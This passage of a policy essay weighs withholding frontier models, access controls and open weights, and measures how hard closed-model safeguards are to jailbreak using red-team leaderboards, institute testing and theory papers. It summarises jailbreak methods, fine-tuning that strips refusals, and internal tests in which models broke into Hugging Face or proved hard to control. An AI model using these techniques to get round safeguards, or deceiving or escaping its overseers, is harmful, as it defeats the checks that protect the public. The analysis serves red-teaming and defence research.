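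Some people would also keep the most capable closed models from the public, or not train them at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

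The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies. It is weaker evidence about the models, because the sources are anonymous and the tests are not public. Much of the fear is also about models that cause harm without being asked to. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people could trick them. Checking customers' passports would not help with that, so this reason for withholding a model applies whoever its users are.

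Several US politicians want the government to have the final say over AI models. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, argued that Congress had failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

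Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The news site Transformer described it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) as one of three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

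The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further by outlawing superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and by pausing the development of advanced AI. The magazine Reason objected in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law either. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Bills still pending when the old Congress ends will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

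Requiring approval before release can keep a dangerous model from the public, but by the time a developer seeks approval, it has built the model and may be using it. A ban on development would also prevent that. To enforce a ban, officials would need a definition of the forbidden systems that they can apply before a system is finished, and a definition broad enough to be safe may cover many harmless systems.

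### Who decides, and who has to wait

Restricting access gives power to whoever grants it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete for access to models. The AI companies that choose among them have a commercial interest too, because selling to vetted customers earns them money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

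Shevlane replies that governments can set the rules for access, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, and that giving everyone a technology doesn't necessarily spread power evenly. When handcuffs became widely available, the police gained more from them than ordinary people did, because the police had the legal right to make arrests. Users who can download a model can do what they like with it, but they gain no say in what others may do.

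The alcohol comparison is the better reply, but the system it describes hardly exists yet. A shop that refuses to sell alcohol to a child is following a public law, whereas Anthropic can withdraw a customer's access at its own discretion. The US government helps review Specialized Access, which adds some public oversight but may not reassure a foreign power company that needs the model to protect its grid. When the government restricted foreigners' access in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and had to suspend both models for everyone. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also decide who gets access, so that Anthropic would no longer choose among its own customers.

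Limited access also shuts out defenders. Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, about 200 organisations were in Project Glasswing or about to join, at most about one for every thousand in that estimate. The estimate seriously weakens the claim that few legitimate users need the dangerous abilities, at least in hacking.

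One reply is to give defenders the results without the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it to write an attack. This extends Shevlane's idea of lending the tool, since the borrower gets only one of its functions. It suits a hospital that wants its software repaired more than it suits a researcher who wants to investigate something new. Some risk remains because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, which is presumably why Anthropic limits the scans to code the customer owns.

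Money is another obstacle. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. But subsidies will not help organisations that can't meet the security requirements, and the organisations with the weakest security may need the help most.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Redwood Research admits that privacy could block its plan for dealing with hacking, which would require monitoring the main model and therefore all its users. Redwood would remove some personal details before human review, but thinks people should stop expecting their questions to powerful models to be private, much as they don't expect privacy in emails to contractors. That is a lot to ask of a security team, whose conversations may describe unrepaired holes in a client's network.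 Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records on cloud systems they control. This would reduce the danger of one company holding everyone's secrets, though Anthropic would still need some way to check the records for misuse.

Withholding a model avoids most of these problems because there are no outside users to select or monitor. But a model kept inside the company can still do harm. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic told Mills. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were in an internal test. An employee could also misuse a withheld model, and a spy could steal its weights. People who favour withholding can answer that a company can watch its own staff more easily than millions of customers, and can cut an internal model off from the internet. Those precautions protect the public only if the company takes them, and outsiders have little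 way to check whether it does.

Other developers may also build an equally capable model. In June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, one company withholding a model would delay the danger by about a year at most. A longer delay would require an agreement among developers or a law that binds them all, and an American law would not bind developers in China.

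## The view that openness is worth the risk and defences belong outside the model

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with advanced hacking skills, and it later published the weights. The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI set for their own customers don't affect what people do with those weights. Some researchers conclude that the world should prepare for almost anyone to have capable models and put most of its effort into other defences, such as repairing software and detecting outbreaks early.

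Two arguments support this view. The first is that the model is the wrong place to stop most misuse, and the second is that the benefits of open weights justify the danger. The first strengthens the second, because missing safeguards matter less if protection comes from elsewhere, but some people accept only one of them. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out plans to fund defences against cyberattacks and outbreaks, though the foundation is tied to a company that sells mainly closed models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, defends open weights but wants controls built into the chips that run them.

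### The missing context

Whether an answer does harm usually depends on what someone does with it, which the model has no information about. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate this with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email may contain a reminder of an approaching deadline and a request to open a file, just as an ordinary office email may. The harm is in the file, which the model never receives. A developer therefore couldn't reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

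A developer can, at least in principle, fix the flaw a jailbreak exploits. But a phisher doesn't need a jailbreak, and neither does someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about bioengineering in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

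Supporters of this view would therefore put the main defences at the points where attackers have to use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. A would-be bioterrorist still has to get materials, grow cells in a laboratory without killing them or becoming infected, and spread the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for outputs such as sexual images of children, which they think models should refuse to produce because the images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also concede that closed models have a potential advantage, because a developer can review hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others outside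 it, and that blanket statements don't help. Given these concessions, the two sides disagree mainly about how much to expect from the model.

The argument from missing context has weakened for hacking since 2024, because models now carry out attacks as well as write text. A model that helps break into a network, as Claude did for the Russian espionage group, must have some information about the target. It still can't verify whether the owner gave permission, so the argument holds for much security testing, but it is less convincing when the task is to steal a ministry's files.

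Defences outside the model also create a burden, which falls mostly on people other than the developer. For example, because anyone can now make a realistic fake video, everyone has to be more careful about what they believe. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of this burden but know of no legal way to make them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to remain widely available. They therefore want protections that don't depend on training models well or keeping them from spreading. They still count alignment (work to make models behave as intended) among the defences, but they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

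They also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. This is a problem for their own proposal, since a hospital that takes months to install a security update can't adapt its defences as quickly as new models appear. Saxe (2026) partly answers this in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* by arguing that attackers are slow to change too. AI that could help them deceive people had been available for a few years without transforming their operations.

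### What open weights offer

A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can keep their questions private. This matters to a clinic with patient records, or to a government that would otherwise send its citizens' data to a foreign company. Open-weight models are also often much cheaper than Claude or GPT, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

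Vonk (2026) points out in *Open weights, no brakes* that the supplier can't take a downloaded model away, raise its price or quietly change it. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a US restriction on foreigners' access led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A business with its own copy of an open model could have carried on working.

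For many countries, open weights are the only realistic way to run a capable model under their own control. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. A government without AI supercomputers can still download a smaller model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

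This independence is only partial. As Gomes acknowledges, a country that can run someone else's model cheaply hasn't gained the ability to train its own. It can keep the version it has, but it depends on a foreign developer for a better one. Saxe worries that if American companies stop publishing strong models, people in democracies may come to rely on Chinese ones, which would then run commands on servers at companies there. Saxe thinks this danger far outweighs the help that American open models would give attackers, but measures neither. The argument also favours American open models over Chinese ones, so it doesn't support every open release.

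Open weights also help safety researchers, who can examine a model's internals and retrain it without asking its developer. Özcan and colleagues note that some developers publish weights partly because they believe public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that direct evidence of the economic benefits of open weights is limited. The closest figure is for open-source software, which would contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, according to one study. The comparison is loose because nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers can read and correct source code.

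### How much one more model adds

Criminals can use almost any useful technology, so the possibility of misuse doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and non-AI tools. The assessment also has to account for existing defences. In 2024, they and a larger group of researchers found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for sexual images of people who hadn't consented.

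GLM-5.3 is a good case for repeating the test on hacking, starting with a comparison to earlier open models. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote a complete exploit, code that takes advantage of a security flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general sale, managed 56. In a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, Mythos Preview at 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor at none.

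The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are too small to show that either is better. The second test is also weak evidence of progress over the older open model, because two equally good models would split four successes that unevenly about one time in eight. Practical trials are more convincing. An Anthropic researcher, who spent less than an hour supervising GLM-5.3 over a day, got it to find unknown browser flaws and build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the research group Epoch AI also used it to build such a page. GLM-5.3 therefore seems a good deal better than earlier open models at finding and exploiting software flaws.

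In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They concluded that the release significantly increases what attackers can do. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and attackers have alternatives to Claude. FAR.AI had estimated that getting past the hacking safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5, another closed model, cost $24. The comparison with Claude doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 adds for an attacker who can use Grok. If Grok can do similar work, GLM-5.3 mainly adds freedom from monitoring and bans.

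Saxe says that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants. GLM-5.3 would save such a team time, but it probably adds more for people who could use an exploit but couldn't write one. Even they would need to do more than find a flaw. GLM-5.3 gave the security firm Irregular its best result for an open model, but it still failed every attempt at 10 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

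Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, and Z.ai released a service that uses it to scan code for flaws. Saxe expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because there are more defenders and they can check their software before releasing it. But users remain exposed to a flaw until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in autumn 2026 that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. He expected an open model as capable as Mythos Preview to speed up existing trouble rather than create a new kind of danger. Many serious software flaws came to light in October, and at the end of that month Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. These discoveries are poor evidence against open models in particular, because the best-known flaws, in the web programming language PHP, were found by researchers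 using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

These comparisons suggest that the 2024 finding of low marginal risk no longer holds for hacking. GLM-5.3 appears to give moderately skilled attackers something they couldn't easily get before, although a couple of months is too short to tell how much damage they will do with it.

### Does restricting weights miss the target?

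Gomes argues that keeping weights private does not fix the more basic weakness. Fine-tuning can remove an open model's safeguards, and customers can often fine-tune closed models too. In a 2024 study that Gomes cites, Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to undo the refusal training of Meta's open Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. On OpenAI's service, this took as few as ten examples and cost less than $0.20.

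The study shows that refusal training is fragile in both kinds of model, but not that they are equally hard to protect. A company that offers fine-tuning receives the customer's training examples, so it can screen them. It can also test the altered model before the customer uses it, keep separate classifiers running and watch for misuse. If these measures fail, it can delete the altered model or withdraw the service. It can also choose not to offer fine-tuning on its most dangerous models. Z.ai can't do any of this with a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's computer.

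Screening the examples wouldn't be enough. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through fine-tuning that looked harmless, so a company would also have to check the resulting model. Hosted fine-tuning is a real weakness in closed models, but the developer can limit it, and it gives little reason to publish the weights.

Gomes argues more convincingly that people who can't get access may turn to unofficial copies or to foreign suppliers with less oversight, so that regulators see less of what happens. The evidence is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The first is about hardware, and the second is about employees using public services, which may well be closed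 models. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows how many would-be attackers do, or whether restrictions cause more harm than they prevent.

Gomes proposes putting tamper-proof parts in new AI chips to check whether users follow agreed rules. The chips would record large training runs, prevent unauthorised copies of the most capable models from running, and report regularly to an oversight body. Removing safeguards takes very little computing, however, so chips that record only large training runs would miss it. Blocking unauthorised copies would also remove much of the appeal of open weights, because a government could no longer run its copy of a leading model without outside approval. Gomes acknowledges that older chips would keep working for years without these controls.

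### Harm that nobody can take back

Özcan and colleagues write, "Open-weight AI models come with no undo button." Once a company publishes a model, it can't withdraw it if testers then discover a dangerous ability. This is a good reason to wait when it is unclear what a model can do, since the company can still publish it later.

Saxe replies that waiting doesn't stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because that would take more cooperation between the United States and China than is likely. That may be true over several years, but a delay of a few months still gives defenders time to repair software, which is the purpose of the adaptation buffer. Developers of open models can provide some of this time themselves, as Z.ai did when it first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners. This arrangement was similar to Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, but much shorter.

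Time helps less if the defences are weak to begin with. A software company can send out a repair within days, but an engineered virus could spread while scientists were still developing a vaccine. The OpenAI Foundation says that controls on equipment and materials, early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, indoor air quality and medical treatments all have to improve. With so much left to improve, it is hard to argue that defences outside the model are ready to replace safeguards in biology.

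People who favour openness can answer that practical obstacles still protect the public. Özcan and colleagues compared two reports on biological misuse, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise, though RAND thought the danger much more urgent. But the comparison dates from July 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible concern.

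Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a reason to treat some biology differently. In a note to their essay, they accept that many developers make image models refuse all nudity. The model can't tell whether the person shown has consented, but users lose little from this blanket refusal compared with what they would lose if a model refused to write any emails. The same reasoning supports refusing advice on growing dangerous viruses, which few people need, even if some of the people refused are vaccine researchers. Users can train refusals out of an open model, so the equivalent there would be for developers to leave that knowledge out from the start.

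Another objection to the marginal-risk test is that it can approve many small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model raises the expected number of serious attacks by 5% over the previous level (an invented figure). Each release would look acceptable on its own, but after 15 of them the number would have doubled. Each release also changes the baseline for the next. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, the developer of another open model with the same abilities can truthfully say that it adds almost no risk.

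Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2024, would show the total risk added by all releases since then. A government planning its defences needs that total, but a developer deciding whether to publish should look at the risk its own model adds, because withholding a model that adds nothing new protects nobody. The decision to release the first model that crosses a dangerous threshold deserves the most scrutiny, because that model adds the most risk and makes every later release look harmless.

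### Release by degrees

Özcan and colleagues propose several degrees of openness. Most models could remain freely available. If a model is too risky for that but valuable to science, the developer could let approved researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to sensitive medical data. Other researchers could work with it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to share openly in any form.

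Approved downloads are much safer than publication, but someone could still copy and leak the file. If 500 people hold the weights and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them in a given year (invented figures), the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. A single leak can defeat the restrictions on access. A sandbox largely avoids this risk because the developer keeps the file. It still allows a good deal of safety research, but users give up privacy and independence from the developer, two of the main reasons for wanting open weights.

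Graded release also depends on developers using similar standards. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek offered an open model that scored higher on general tests of ability. General scores don't measure weapons risk, so both companies may have judged their own models correctly. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set common thresholds and tests. Licence terms can't replace these, since Meta's licence banned military use of its open models but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

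## Are the safeguards of closed models getting harder to break?

Some closed models have become much harder to break, but only at a few companies and mostly in a few subjects. The most striking sign of progress is still the pair of biology tests in the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report, where the time an expert needed to break the safeguards rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

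### What two models can show

The two tests show that at least one developer had made a model that withstood the publicly available attacks and took a skilled person most of a working day to break.

Two models are too few to show how fast safeguards are improving in general. The institute doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, Xander Davies said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others' took about five hours. That is a tenfold gap between models of roughly the same age. Some of the fortyfold gap between the two biology tests may therefore be due to which company made each model rather than when it was made.

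The choice of subject also makes the trend look better than it is, because biology is one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies' team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biology, but only about ten minutes to break them on other kinds of harmful request. The institute found that models sometimes answered harmful requests without any jailbreak. The institute suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend, because a developer can block more requests without annoying many customers. If so, the progress in biology may be hard to repeat in hacking.

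Davies calls hours of expert effort a "pretty rough" measure. The hours depend on the testers' skill and knowledge of the system. When the institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some guardrails, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so they could examine others separately. An equally skilled outsider without this help would probably have needed longer.

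Testers also improve with practice. Davies said the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If a model released next year also takes seven hours to break, its safeguards may still be better than today's, because the testers will have better tools. But that result would still be bad news for the developer, because criminals can improve their tools too.

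More capable models don't reliably have stronger safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on a test of graduate-level science with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies described a slight upward trend, far smaller than the gains companies had made by investing in defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands requests that a weaker monitoring model can't.

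Safeguards improved more slowly across a longer series of models than in the two biology tests. The finding by Bengio and colleagues that attackers succeed about half the time within ten tries comes from developers' figures for prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to get around safeguards. The success rate fell only slightly across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. These attacks cover much more than biology, which may explain the smaller improvement.

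### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 makes it easier to compare companies, because its researchers ran the same attacks on every model. The project's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes how they combined known jailbreak methods into 1,500 attacks. Software put together 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. Some of the methods came from public forums and code collections, where FAR.AI thinks a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

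The researchers tested the attacks in five fields: biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, they first tried each attack on only eight harmful requests per field. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on the field's full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of the full set, which was FAR.AI's threshold.

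| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

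The low prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but no particular skill. Skill makes a large difference. Someone who picked two of the expert's 500 attacks at random would have had about a 95% chance of getting at least one universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks mostly did well against the same models and in the same fields as the random attacks, which suggests that developers could find many of their models' weak points with cheap automated tests.

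But a universal jailbreak in one field may not work in another. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, even among the expert's attacks, while the same kind of test had found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. So xAI seems to have improved its defences in biology without making the model more secure overall.

Even the result for biology is uncertain because the automatic grader missed many successful attacks. When Timm and colleagues checked it against human judgements of 600 answers, it wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the three-quarters mark. Some attacks could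 still pass, as the ten universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 show. Timm and colleagues say that the errors don't change how the models compare, though the missed successes probably make the leaderboard undercount jailbreaks.

### What a clean result leaves open

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks doesn't mean that none exists. If three in every 1,000 possible attacks worked against Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. FAR.AI's ingredients can form more than 100 million different attacks, so about 300,000 would work at that rate. The expert's 500 failures make such a high rate less likely, since the expert's attacks on Grok succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones. But even a much lower rate would leave plenty of jailbreaks for an attacker to find.

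FAR.AI also left out the attacks that worry developers most. It fixed every attack in advance, whereas a determined attacker studies each refusal and adapts. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said this was not the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

Testing of GPT-5.6 shows how much this omission matters. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's technical document for the model, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, without seeming to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

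FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol after launch, so the model's clean result may partly reflect those repairs. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 is a poor guide to what an expert would have to spend, because it describes someone who tries ready-made attacks until one works. At $500 an hour (an invented rate), ten hours of a specialist's time would cost $5,000. FAR.AI itself uses its prices to compare models, not to estimate what a real attacker would pay.

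Automation can also replace some of the specialist's time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that automated search had cheaply broken two of the strongest deployed classifiers, using accounts exempt from bans. In June, a week after Anthropic launched Fable 5, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) reported on four families of automated attack against the two models, covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Franco concluded that even the best models remain breakable under sustained automated pressure. This is compatible with FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5, because getting some harmful answers across ten categories is much easier than finding one method that gets them across most of a heavily defended field.

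The leaderboard is also little help in judging whether the best models are still improving. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, and a test that two generations of models pass completely can't show whether the second is stronger. A harder test, with attacks that adapt, might show a difference. However, FAR.AI says that in recent tests by its own team and others, Anthropic's and OpenAI's current safeguards were much more robust than their early versions. It attributes this to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July.

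### The weakest model within reach

If attackers can choose between models, the weakest safeguards on the market matter more than the strongest. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will keep trying models until one complies, unless they first settle for a less serious crime or attract a security team's attention.

If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times as expensive to break, average safeguards would improve. But that would do nothing to stop an attacker who only wanted help that Grok 4.5 could give, because breaking Grok would still cost $58. A modest improvement to Grok's safeguards would do more to protect the public from that attacker.

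FAR.AI's public ranking could help attackers find a model with weak safeguards. Without it, an attacker might try the well-defended companies first, giving each of them a chance to notice. FAR.AI accepts this risk because it hopes publicity will push the lowest-ranked companies to improve, and it sent the full findings to the developers before publication.

The security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom when it added both models to its index in August. A later ranking on F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third, ahead of Claude Opus 5. F5 uses its own tests, so this doesn't show what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.7, but it fits FAR.AI's claim that a company can catch up by adopting known defences. If xAI has done so, and the older Grok is also unavailable or better protected, the cheapest route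 for attackers may already have become more expensive.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

Comparing successive models from one company shows change over time more clearly, because differences between companies can't explain the results. OpenAI released several models in the second half of 2026, and their safeguards didn't improve steadily.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single reference chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The UK institute's specialists still found universal jailbreaks that OpenAI had to fix. A search on this scale should remove many weaknesses that a criminal could find on a small budget, but it evidently left some that experts could find in hours.

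OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. The company had added new safety training, and it tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to catch any old weaknesses that return.

Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reached ChatGPT's users in October with some of the same improvements. According to the Chinese news report by Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙), *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, both resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, at every level of effort allowed to the simulated attacker. GPT-6 Sol also scored 0.980 on a test of severe biological and chemical threats, compared with 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these scores are the share of requests that a model handled safely, failures fell from 4.6% to 2.0%. The new models' safety scores for hacking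 were about the same as before, which again suggests that biological misuse is easier to guard against than hacking.

The trend then partly reversed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the November models had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly fixed.

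An outside test shows how sudden such a loss can be. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and asked them to help get dangerous DNA orders past DNA manufacturers' safety checks. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, one version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models tested this way had refused them all. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the model sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one before helping, but that the advice might still have worked for the dangerous one.

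SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, eleven days before the public launch. The updated model refused every request even with the classifiers off. In versions with the full customer safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request from the start, so the model's failure to refuse would not have put the public at risk by itself. But without the update, the model would have refused almost nothing to anyone who got past the classifiers, and OpenAI also switches classifiers off for some trusted users.

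SecureBio's result shows that a new model can lose a protection its predecessors had, though it concerns direct requests and so doesn't show how hard the corrected model is to jailbreak. Developers retrain models every few months and have to check each time that the safeguards still work. Outside testers caught this failure within four days of getting access. A company that skipped outside testing, or gave testers only the fully protected version, could easily have missed it.

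### What mathematics rules out

Two theoretical results suggest that safeguards will never be perfect. One concerns the model's training and the other concerns filters.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) treats a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Training makes the bad source rare but doesn't remove it. Each sentence in a prompt is evidence about which source the text is coming from, and the model continues the text accordingly. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, some prompt can make the bad behaviour likely, and that longer prompts can make it more likely.

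An example with invented numbers shows why making a behaviour rare gives limited protection. Suppose the odds of the bad source start at one to a million, and each sentence in a prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. After six sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are a hundred to one in favour of the bad source. If better training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

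The proof assumes that the bad behaviour keeps some probability, however small, so it doesn't apply to knowledge that the model never acquired. It also assumes that text from the two sources differs enough for a prompt to keep shifting the odds, and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. It covers only the model, but in a real product a classifier may stop the conversation before the prompt has its effect. The theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and finding one could take an attacker too long to be practical.

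*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) concludes that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety. The paper relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that some problems need a certain amount of computing time and nobody can find a shortcut. It proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model has enough computing power to work out what such a prompt means, and the filter doesn't. The paper also proves a related result for filters that check answers.

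Harmful prompts of this kind are easy to write for the models that Ball and colleagues construct, but the theorem shows only that such models exist, not that every model has this weakness. A developer can also avoid the theorem's assumptions. It can give the filter more computing power, at greater expense, or let the filter use the numbers inside the model, as Anthropic's probe and some of Astra's classifiers do. It can also block whatever the filter can't interpret, though this would inconvenience some honest users. None of these measures guarantees safety, but each may make attacks harder.

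Both results support OpenAI's and Anthropic's admission that they can't promise to stop every jailbreak. Neither result sets an upper limit on how much time or money a jailbreak can take, so the difference between ten minutes and seven hours, or between $58 and more than $14,000, is consistent with both.

### How the trend looks under each standard

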